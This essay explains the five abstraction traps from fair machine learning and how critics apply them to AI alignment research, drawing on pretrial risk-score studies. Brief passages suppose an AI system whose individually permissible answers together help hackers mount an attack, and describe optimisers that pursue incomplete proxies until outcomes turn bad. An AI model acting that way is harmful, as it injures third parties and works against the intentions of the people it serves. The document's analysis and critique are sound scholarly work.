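# The abstraction traps and the sociotechnical critique of AI alignment research

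## What are the five abstraction traps?

The abstraction traps are five errors that researchers can make when they try to build a social good such as fairness into software. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named them in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper about fair machine learning, the attempt to make programs that learn from data without treating some groups of people worse than others. They thought the field was looking for fairness in the algorithm, when fairness depends on the court or employer that uses the algorithm.

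The five traps are framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism. Critics have since applied the same argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. They say alignment researchers repeat the mistake by studying "the model" in isolation. Other researchers reply that some of the worst dangers lie in the model itself, whatever surrounds it. The dispute depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

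### Abstraction, models and alignment

Abstraction in computing means leaving out detail on purpose. A programmer who stores a number under the name "total" doesn't need to know where the number sits in the computer's memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses a similar example to explain the view that computational abstraction hides information without destroying it, since a lower layer of the machine still has to handle whatever the upper layer ignores. Carried far enough, abstraction turns a whole program into a black box, which an engineer can describe completely by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate.

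A programmer can ignore memory allocation because a lower layer of the software handles it. Abstraction works less well when the detail left out is a person, such as the judge who reads the output, because no layer of the software accounts for that person.

Here, a model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. Most people use models only through AI systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and counts content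 filters as part of the system.

A sociotechnical system includes the AI system and the people, organisations and rules that make the AI system work as it does. The traps are based on this idea, which comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology.

Alignment means making an AI behave as some specified people intend, or by values they endorse, but the word leaves open which people and which values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers also disagree about what should be aligned, and they find three ideals in the technical literature. Under the first, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the task its user or developer sets. Under the second, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen bad social trends where people deploy it, so the object to align is no longer just a technical artefact.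 The third concerns future systems much more capable than people, and requires that they not pursue ends that would set them against human control. Work on all three is called alignment, though Casper and colleagues remark that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

Much of the practical work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique of the current era, in use at all the leading labs. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. To turn such a model into an assistant,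 developers first train it to follow instructions. Then they collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the original model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works without a definition of "helpful" because raters only have to recognise helpful answers. Lambert notes that human feedback is now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on mathematics and code where a computer can check the answer. But the result is still a changed set of weights, so it is natural to speak of "an aligned model", much as researchers in 2019 spoke of a fair algorithm.

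### Three frames around one risk score

The main example in the 2019 paper is the pretrial risk score. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home on a promise to return, goes home on bail, or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a statistical prediction to help. One widely known tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. Its documentation, APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), states that the tool does not replace the judge's discretion.

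Can such a score be fair? Selbst and colleagues answer that the question contains a category error. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as criminal justice and employment, and the score is only a component of one. A gearbox, similarly, has no top speed, though the car does. (The comparison has limits. A gearbox does have a weight of its own, and a good deal of the later argument about AI comes down to which properties are like speed and which are like weight.)

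The paper then distinguishes three frames, or places to draw the line around the thing under study. In the algorithmic frame, the researcher takes the data and labels as given and looks only at how well the model connects them. For a risk score, that means how often it correctly predicts a missed hearing, including for people who were not in the training data. Fairness has no definition inside this frame because it leaves out who the people are and where the labels came from.

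The data frame includes the algorithm's inputs and outputs. A researcher can ask whether arrest records reflect how people behave or where the police patrol, and whether the risk score errs more often for one racial group. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame, and it produces formal measures and guarantees. The sociotechnical frame adds the decisions of people and institutions. Its output is whether the defendant is released or detained, and Selbst and colleagues think we should judge a court's fairness by that outcome.

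### The framing trap, in numbers

A designer falls into the framing trap by leaving out part of the system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. With risk scores, the missing part is usually the judge. A designer might promise that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit. In making that promise, the designer assumes that judges do what the tool recommends. But Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) note in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations...* that the vast majority of jurisdictions with these tools treat the recommendations as advice, which judges need not follow.

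In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends detention for 20 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation to detain but override some recommendations to release.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 20 | 20 |
| Tool recommends release | 80 | 80 |
| Share of release recommendations that judges override | 5% | 15% |
| Extra people in detention | 4 | 12 |
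| Total in detention | 24 | 32 |

There is no gap between the groups in the tool's recommendations, but there is a gap of eight percentage points in the court's decisions. Even the most careful audit of the recommendations would miss it.

If the tool recommends detaining a share *d* of a group and judges override a share *o* of its release recommendations, the group's detention rate is *d* + (1 − *d*)*o*. When *d* is the same for both groups, the gap between their detention rates is (1 − *d*) times the difference between their override rates, here 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. A more lenient tool widens the gap because it leaves more release recommendations for judges to override. At *d* = 10%, the gap would be nine percentage points.

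If the designer wanted equal detention at 24% and could change only the tool, the tool would have to recommend detention for about 10.6% of group B and 20% of group A. Viewed on its own, it would look badly skewed. The change would also work only if judges kept overriding the tool at the same rates, which they might not. So a tool can pass a fairness test and still be used in an unfair court, or fail the test and help produce equal treatment. Equal override rates would close the gap but still raise detention above the level the tool recommended. At a 10% override rate for both groups, 28% of each group would be detained instead of 20%.

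The example shows that equal recommendations are not evidence of equal detention unless we also know what judges do with the recommendations. It does not show that real judges behave this way.

### Portability and formalism

The portability trap is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn early to admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning makes this habit easy to keep because the field groups problems by their form. Predicting who will commit another crime, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee all count as classification, so a better classification algorithm seems to improve all three.

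Selbst and colleagues argue that fair machine learning kept the habit by treating a definition of fairness as one more reusable part. They cite a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier, as well as work on repairing training data that two of the five, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write. Methods like these rest on assumptions about the world that can hold in one setting and fail in another. One method may assume that the recorded data closely reflect the facts that matter, and another that the groups are broadly alike with respect to the task.

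Moving a hiring algorithm into a courtroom would be an obvious mismatch, but even two courts in different counties may differ enough to cause trouble. The Public Safety Assessment makes some allowance for this. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, decision makers should combine the scores with a locally developed table of release conditions. The rule for acting on the scores is therefore local, but the factors used to calculate them stay the same across jurisdictions.

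A machine learning researcher might reasonably ask why standard techniques for adapting a model to new data don't solve the problem. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" argues that these techniques represent a new context only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, that is, in how often each combination of characteristics and outcomes occurs. If judges in the new county distrust scores, or people there have a different idea of what is fair, the distribution may not reflect it. Avoiding the framing trap also makes a model harder to use elsewhere, because a designer who builds one court's habits into it has fitted it to that court.

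The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Part of the difficulty is that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. In the best-known dispute, ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had different error rates for different groups. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate across groups.

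Both sides can be right, as another invented example shows. Of 100 defendants in each group, 50 in the first and 20 in the second would miss their hearing. A tool flags 80% of these people in both groups, and in both groups 80% of the people it flags would in fact miss their hearing. By these two measures, it treats the groups alike. But in the first group it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who would have turned up, or 20%, while in the second it wrongly flags 4 of 80, or 5%. As long as the underlying rates differ and the tool makes errors, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups.

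Mathematics can show that the measures conflict, but not which one should take priority. That choice has to depend on the setting. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant drops out of the process, while a wrongly accepted one leads to an unnecessary interview. In a bail hearing, a person wrongly flagged may stay in jail.

Selbst and colleagues also have a deeper objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on a formula. They write that fairness can be "procedural, contextual, and contestable". Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. American employment law uses a numerical guideline, the 80% rule, which compares how often different groups pass a selection test. Researchers had turned the rule into a formal measure of bias, but in law it only starts the inquiry. The employer may then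 show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the worker may show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. For a pretrial score, the corresponding procedure might let a defence lawyer challenge the result before the judge because the data contain a mistake or the client's situation is unusual, but a measure of error rates would not account for that right.

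### Ripple effects and solutionism

The ripple effect trap is the failure to account for how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. Before courts used risk scores, a probation officer made a recommendation based on observation and the judge formed a view. Given a score, some judges may defer to it because it looks rigorous, while others may resent a private company's intrusion into their work. Their response may change as they see more cases, and the balance of influence between judges and the other people in the courtroom may shift too.

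Defendants can adapt as well. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire, and one question asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants could easily guess that a low number would help them. If the designers calibrated the score on honest answers, widespread lying would change what the score measures.

The change in values is slower and probably harder to notice. At sentencing, a risk score estimates how dangerous a person is. Keeping dangerous people off the streets is only one of at least seven recognised reasons for punishment, which also include rehabilitation and deterrence. Selbst and colleagues worry that courts will come to favour it because it is the one with a number attached. They also imagine a county that adopts a tool to release more people and then, after an election, uses the same tool to keep people in jail. They arrive at these possibilities by reasoning,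 with support from studies of other technologies. How often each occurs in courts is an empirical question.

The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may involve no technology. A researcher who starts from an algorithm can widen the frame to include the data, then the judge, then the police, and still never ask whether to build the algorithm at all. In pretrial detention, one alternative to a better risk score is to presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent offence, since those defendants would then need no score. Missing a hearing may also be a sign of poverty more than of risk.

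Selbst and colleagues expect modelling to fail, however much context it includes, when people still disagree about what fairness requires or when the situation is too complex to observe or compute. In the first case, code fixes one definition of fairness while the political debate continues to change it. In the second, they recommend "heavy resistance" to new technology. That is a strong conclusion, because the existing human process may be just as opaque, and they themselves call the unaided judgements of probation officers and judges riddled with potential for bias. They therefore ask researchers to compare a proposed score with present practice as well as with other algorithms and policies.

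### The five questions in reverse order

For practical use, Selbst and colleagues suggest taking the traps in the opposite order from the one in which they introduce them. A designer would ask:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate to this situation at all? (solutionism)
2. Will its effects on the people and institutions around it be predictable enough that the original problem stays the same? (ripple effect)
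3. Can it accommodate fairness as something with procedures, a context and room for dispute? (formalism)
4. Does it fit the actual setting in which people will use it? (portability)
5. Does the analysis include the data and the people relevant to fairness in that setting? (framing)

The order matters because a "no" to the first question makes the other four unnecessary. In the pretrial case, the designer would start from the goal of reducing detention and ask whether a score serves it. Sometimes the law has already decided, as when Pennsylvania required a risk assessment for sentencing. The designer would then run a pilot study to learn whether judges follow the recommendations. After that, the designer would give defendants a way to contest the result, check the algorithm's assumptions against the local court, and specify which decision the fairness claim covers. In the table above, for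 example, the claim was true of recommendations but false of detention. A designer may stop partway and build, provided the published work reports what the examination found as limits on the result.

The paper argues from concepts and cases. It reports no experiment and does not measure how common the traps are or how much harm they do. It describes most individual contributions to fair machine learning as excellent on their own terms, and it calls abstraction essential to computer science. It concedes that including every relevant person and institution in an abstraction would eliminate the benefits of abstracting. It recommends including at least one social element alongside the technical one, and stating which parts of the larger system the fairness claim covers.

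They also don't reject mathematics. A formal definition can address a real concern of a particular group, provided that nobody mistakes it for the whole of fairness. For researchers who have no court or employer to work with, they ask only that a paper state clearly the contexts in which its results may not hold.

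## Where does the critique come from, and how did it reach alignment research?

The abstraction traps draw on about seventy years of research into what happens when people put new machines into workplaces, villages and hospitals. The oldest case comes from British coal mining, where small groups of men had organised their own work along a short face of coal. Mechanised longwall mining used a much longer face and divided the work differently. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) found that the new method broke up the groups, and that both output and safety had depended on them. Comparing only the old and new equipment would not have revealed this loss.

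The study changed the unit of analysis from the machinery to the machinery and miners together. Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace to it the practice of treating a unit of production as a "socio-technical system". They later compared mining methods at different levels of mechanisation in North West Durham. In some teams there, every man learned several skills, could take on whatever task came next and received an equal share of a common wage. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, report that miners kept much of their autonomy through later changes in technology and pay, but finally lost it when full automation brought surveillance. So mechanisation did not always destroy the groups. The result depended on how the particular machine and organisation fitted together, which a designer who falls into the framing trap leaves out.

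### Critics inside artificial intelligence

Similar arguments reached AI in the 1980s. Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) examined how people used a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had built in a plan of what a user would do, but the machine could detect little of what users did, and its help misled them when they departed from the plan. Suchman concluded that people use plans as rough guides and decide what to do based on the circumstances. A designer who mistakes the plan for what people will actually do is making an error close to the formalism trap.

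Philip Agre criticised AI while working as a researcher in the field, and later moved to the social sciences. *Critical Technical Practice and Democracy* (2017) summarises his view that AI researchers wrote programs that depended on a philosophy of mind, whether they knew it or not, but did not treat the programs as tests of that philosophy. When a program failed, they looked for a technical cause. Masis (2025) explains in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that Agre saw AI as a kind of mathematised philosophy, full of inherited metaphors. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre proposed that research focus less on abstract processes in the head and more on what people do in the world. His diagnosis helps explain the solutionism trap, since someone who finds a technical cause for every failure will also tend to look for a technical remedy.

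Agre wanted researchers to question their own assumptions as part of ordinary technical work, which he called a critical technical practice. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, he wrote that this would require a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in critique. He had found that AI researchers responded to criticism, however scholarly, by saying that the critic had failed to understand some basic point. Selbst and colleagues, who were also criticising their own field, name both Suchman and Agre as forerunners.

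### Four theories behind the traps

Selbst and colleagues pair four of the traps with theories from science and technology studies (STS). They pair the framing trap with "heterogeneous engineering", a term from the sociologist John Law's study of Portuguese expansion. It means working on people and institutions at the same time as equipment. A mobile phone, for example, needs a network operator, a regulator and agreed standards as well as a battery before anyone can make a call.

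Law's collection with Wiebe Bijker, *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), opens with a more dramatic case. On 17 October 1989 an earthquake brought down the Cypress Structure, a two-level section of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, California, and killed many of the people trapped between the decks. Bijker and Law trace the causes of the collapse. The concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried that the road might collapse in an earthquake. The authorities had postponed plans to strengthen it because political decisions about priorities and taxation had left them without the money.

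Bijker and Law conclude that the idea of a "pure" technology is nonsense. But the example also helps the other side of the dispute about AI. The weakness was in the pillars, and engineers could recognise it there without studying the state's budget. More money would have helped only if someone had used it to strengthen the structure. The politics explains why nobody fixed the flaw, but not where it was.

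The portability trap draws on the idea of a script, which Akrich (1987) developed in *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* from studies of electrical equipment in Africa and French Polynesia. When designers make an object, they build in assumptions about who will use it, what those people can do and who will pay. Like a film script, the object then has roles that people may or may not agree to play.

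One of Akrich's cases was a solar lighting kit with a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Its sponsor was AFME, a French government agency that promoted new energy sources and wanted to help the French solar cell industry find a market. The wires had a fixed length and nonstandard plugs, so people could not easily adapt the kit to the size of a room. Nobody outside the capital sold the right lamps or batteries. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year instead. The kit had no separate switch, so people had to turn the light on and off at the lamp, which was usually out of reach.

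The designers chose the plugs and sealed batteries to stop people from interfering with the kit. They kept the wires short because longer ones would have reduced its performance, and left out a separate switch because it might have given users a way into the circuit. They wanted the kit to work whatever anyone did to it, because they had to satisfy the agency and the governments that would receive it as a gift, not the people who would use it. In the English version of the study, in Bijker and Law's book, Akrich admits that she did not see why the plugs mattered until she had left Paris and watched people use the kit.

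Selbst and colleagues summarise this research as a story of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. But in Akrich's account, the generators did well. In rural Senegal an administration gave them to village youth groups, which lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. The administration paid for the machine and the fuel tank let each user pay for their own fuel, so nobody needed a complicated agreement about costs. The generator fitted into village life although its makers had designed it for other countries, while the kit, designed specifically for developing countries, did not. So portability depends on whether people in the new setting can fill the roles the object requires, or make up workable ones of their own, as well as on whether the designer had that setting in mind.

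For the formalism trap, Selbst and colleagues draw on the work of the sociologist Trevor Pinch and of Bijker, a historian of technology. In their theory, a new technology first goes through a period of interpretive flexibility, when different groups see different problems for it to solve and designers produce competing versions. Closure comes when the influential groups consider the problem solved, whether or not the solution is the best one. One of Pinch and Bijker's examples is the air-filled bicycle tyre, which was introduced to reduce vibration. Many cyclists didn't care about vibration, but they changed their minds when the tyre won races and came to be seen as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

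Selbst and colleagues worried that the same thing would happen to fairness. If researchers agree that mathematics can define fairness, they may count a system as fair because it contains a fairness formula, even though the people who face the system in court had no say in the definition. "Alignment" is open to the same kind of redefinition because it has at least three competing ideals behind it. A developer could choose the one that is easiest to measure and declare the problem solved.

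The ripple effect trap draws on a 1986 study by Stephen Barley of radiology departments at two hospitals. The departments were similar, and both had introduced CT scanners, but they ended up organising the work very differently. The scanners unsettled the relationship between radiologists, who interpret the images, and technologists, who operate the equipment. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisational research, describes how radiologists who did not understand the scanner eventually had to yield to technologists who did. Selbst and colleagues emphasise that the two groups were already competing for authority and that the scanner gave them something new to compete over. Barley's explanation is open to dispute, since *Same technology, different outcome?*, a 2010 reanalysis, interprets his data differently.

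Akrich's work describes a larger ripple effect, in which electricity supply became part of how the state in the Ivory Coast dealt with its citizens. Village elders used to allocate land according to need, and the allocation could change. Before bringing electricity to a village, the authorities required a permanent division of its land into private and public, so that the power lines could run over public land. In recently built towns, they used the electricity bill to collect local taxes.

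For the solutionism trap, Selbst and colleagues point to a debate in human-computer interaction about when it is right to design nothing, rather than to a comparable case.

### From fairness to AI safety

AI safety researchers worry about machines that might pursue goals. Coal-cutting equipment, lighting kits and scanners do not, so it isn't obvious that lessons from them carry over.

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, were early in applying all five traps to AI safety, as well as to fair machine learning and research on robots and vehicles that operate around people. In their history, each subfield grew up around one danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning and accidents for robotics. They knew the field they were criticising. Their number included Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible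 AI, and Nathan Lambert, who later wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Andrus and colleagues give AI safety considerable credit for its approach to framing. In ordinary AI research, people choose how to represent a problem, optimise a model and then integrate it into a larger system. AI safety researchers asked whether the objective was right, given what might happen after integration. They also considered longer periods and wider effects, including arms races between developers. Andrus and colleagues regard all three subfields as attempts to escape the framing trap, but think researchers sometimes still draw the frame too narrowly.

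They are more critical about the other traps. They expect all three subfields to be at risk from formalism, and they say AI safety considers ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". On solutionism, they warn that vague laws let powerful companies set their own standards, as they think happened with European data protection. As a remedy, they want graduate training to have AI researchers spend long periods working with clients on real social problems, much as medical and law students do in clinics.

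Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) explain the worry about formalism more precisely in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. They say AI safety researchers ask whether a formal model represents every source of human concern as uncertainty, so that a machine could learn a probability for every logically possible preference. This is attractive because the designer doesn't have to decide which values are at stake in, say, a school; the machine is supposed to infer them from how people behave. But teachers and parents might want to argue about which values are at stake, and this approach lets the designer avoid that argument.

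This is a rather thin case against alignment research. Andrus and colleagues discuss most of the traps for three subfields at once. Their example of a neglected ripple effect is automated vehicles, and they criticise researchers for modelling the effects on traffic without asking whether such vehicles should become the main form of transport. They don't identify an alignment method that failed because of a trap. Much of what they criticise is formal theory about idealised agents, while practical alignment work now consists largely of training and testing language models. Critics therefore have to argue separately that the traps apply to these newer methods.

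The argument reached a wider audience in 2023, as governments started to spend money on AI safety. The United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models when the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter in *Science*. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

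Lazar's later comments suggest that the "only" still left room for studying models. He helped organise a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 that brought AI safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that he wanted to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. The workshop's proposals included a method from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system.

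The alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped devise one of the game-theoretic methods that Andrus and colleagues questioned, provided one of the better arguments for the critics. He and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when an optimiser pursues a proxy that omits some of what a person cares about.

Suppose a city divides 12 units of money among parks, buses and libraries, and the value of each service is the square root of what it receives. An equal split gives each service 4 units, for a total value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Software that maximises only the value of parks and buses would give them 6 units each and leave nothing for libraries. The software's measure would rise from 4 to about 4.9, while the true total would fall from 6 to about 4.9. The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, optimising an incomplete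 proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by the standards of the person whose preferences it is meant to represent.

At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the same result to a group of people who each care about a different thing. If the designers leave out the library users, optimisation makes those users worse off than before. This claim is close to the framing trap, and it has a proof. Some participants questioned how well the result fits real systems, because the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. Library users who also ride the buses might still be better off overall.

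Other speakers had tried to widen the group whose values go into training. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from marginalised groups in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules. In both projects, the rules differed from those developers had written. Anthropic's team then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, and the model with the public's rules showed slightly less bias. Participants asked whether a private company should run such a process at all, and whether a search for consensus favours the majority. Both projects addressed the social question of whom to consult, but the intervention was still a change in how developers train a model.

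### Großmann's case against alignment as a solution

The broadest recent version of the critique is *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026), which argues that alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not make society safe.

Großmann's argument about definition starts from two ways to use the word "misaligned". People may judge an AI system by its consequences, but then the verdict can change long afterwards. Großmann imagines a system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. This would have looked fine at the time, but if transformers later caused severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect. Alternatively, people may judge a system against a target fixed in advance, but then they have to choose among values that conflict, are hard to infer from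 behaviour and change over time, partly because of AI.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reply that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process, since people will never agree on a single set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, because societies can agree on elections and courts while disagreeing about almost everything those institutions decide.

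Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. He cites proofs that checking an alignment property over every possible input is computationally intractable in the worst case for simple networks, and impossible for systems that can carry out any computation. Testing a finite number of cases cannot provide that guarantee either. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

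Großmann grants that worst-case results do not rule out success on narrow problems. This part of his argument draws little on STS, because the mathematical limits would apply even to a model that was never deployed. Those limits also do not settle how much confidence testing can give short of proof, which is the kind of confidence people usually have in complicated machinery.

His argument about sufficiency is closer to the traps, and he cites Selbst and colleagues for it. He says that alignment does not compose, meaning that good behaviour in each part does not guarantee good behaviour in the whole. There is experimental evidence that agents with safety training can behave worse in groups, but his hypothetical cases require only one AI system. In one, a small group of hackers encounters a target that runs unfamiliar software. An aligned AI system explains the architecture, interprets some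 logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they may make the attack possible. In another, AI makes comments or applications so easy to file that their volume overwhelms offices set up to handle what people could file without it.

An alignment researcher could object that the aim was always to prevent catastrophe, not every harm. Großmann replies that this assumes we can identify catastrophic risks in advance, which is difficult in a complex society. But even if some catastrophes may be impossible to foresee, that is no reason to neglect the ones researchers can foresee and might prevent by changing a model. Großmann also calls alignment an important form of risk control and says research on it has value.

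### Three strengths of the thesis

Critics of alignment research make at least three different claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The most modest claim is that work on the model is insufficient. Großmann's argument about composition supports it, and so does the word "inadequate" in Lazar and Nelson's letter. One realistic route from a well-behaved model to a bad outcome is enough to establish it. Work on the model can still be essential, just as good brakes are essential to road safety but not enough to ensure it.

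A much bolder claim is that statements about a model's safety are meaningless without a context. Selbst and colleagues make this claim about fairness with their category-error argument. To extend it to all of AI safety, a critic would have to show that no property relevant to safety belongs to the model alone, the way weight belongs to a gearbox. One dangerous capability or tendency that stays with a model across many settings would be a counterexample. Großmann doesn't go this far, since he accepts that people can in principle test whether a model is aligned with a specified target.

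Another claim is that model-level work misdirects money, time and attention. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that society already needs. Lazar and Nelson report that companies cut trust and safety teams while funding safety research. This would be an example of misdirected effort if the funding caused the cuts, but they report only that both happened. To support the claim, a critic would have to show what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. Showing that alignment is insufficient would not be enough, because an incomplete measure can still be the best use of the next year of research. A defender would also have to show more than that claims about models are meaningful, since people can spend too much on a meaningful question.

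## Is safety a property of the model or of the system it sits in?

Alignment researchers usually call a model safe because it behaved well in their tests. Critics consider this an example of the framing trap, because the tests leave out the users, employers and attackers who help determine whether anyone gets hurt. Some go further and say that a safety claim about a model alone is meaningless. Courts are a good first example because researchers have measured what real judges did with risk scores.

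### What Kentucky's judges did with a risk score

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that handing bail decisions to a risk-scoring algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. Kentucky had already tried something less drastic in June 2011, when a state law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions but still let them decide.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson studied the results using data on more than a million criminal cases. The 42% estimate had assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions, but judges still made them. Judges changed the way they set bail considerably, yet pretrial release rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

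Kentucky's law changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what effect the score itself had. Albright (2025) isolated one of these changes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. To calculate the score, a court officer used a simple checklist, adding up points for things like an earlier missed hearing or a pending case. The officer then phoned a judge and reported only a level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24. The judge decided in a few minutes.

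The law did not change the checklist or the risk levels. It required officers to report the level in every case, which had been optional, and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. High-risk defendants received no recommendation in either period, so they served as the comparison group. Relative to them, lenient decisions, meaning those that didn't require money, rose by 50% for everyone else. Part of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level before and now had to hear it. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at defendants just above and just below the line between low and moderate risk. These defendants have different levels but get the same recommendation,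 so a jump in leniency at that line shows that judges are using the levels. By this measure, judges had used them in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

Albright uses blame to explain why a recommendation matters to a judge who already has the prediction. In the paper's model, a judge who sets money bail is worse off if the defendant stays in jail, and a judge who doesn't set it is worse off if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime.

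As an invented example, suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss is then 0.5. Without money bail, the chance of misconduct is 15% and the judge counts the blame for it as a loss of 4 units, for an expected loss of 0.6, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. The judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong, which reduces the loss from blame to 3 units. The expected loss from release drops to 0.45, so the judge releases the defendant, while still predicting a 15% chance of misconduct.

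The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. They are still strong evidence that the frame matters, because the decisions changed while the predictive model stayed fixed. The cut-off was also a political choice. About 90% of defendants fell below it, whereas judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases. A legislature that wanted to preserve existing practice could have used the same checklist but recommended release only below 4 points.

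### Scores against judges

Researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of cases and decided the others without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still went against it in roughly three cases out of ten. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

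This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done without it. Randomisation avoids this problem by making the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 30 more of these people in one group than in the other, the judge has also imposed 30 fewer needless cash bails there. Researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either.

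Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the tool deciding alone. They estimated that the tool would have required cash bail from more people who would not have committed a new crime. Llama 3, a language model, also did worse than the judge.

Evidence from other courts is more favorable to the tools. Anwar and colleagues found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time, while 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. The judges who agreed most released over three times as many defendants as those who agreed least, yet their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail in one American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode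 it. For most of those judges, overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

So a county considering buying a risk score can't work out the score's effects from its error rates alone. It also needs to know about its judges, and observable factors left half of the variation that Anwar and colleagues found among judges unexplained. But these studies also depend on facts about the tools. The Wisconsin researchers could say that the tool would be too harsh on its own, and Angelova and colleagues measured judges against the algorithm. The court evidence supports the claim that studying the model is insufficient, but not the bolder claim that facts about the model are meaningless.

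### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

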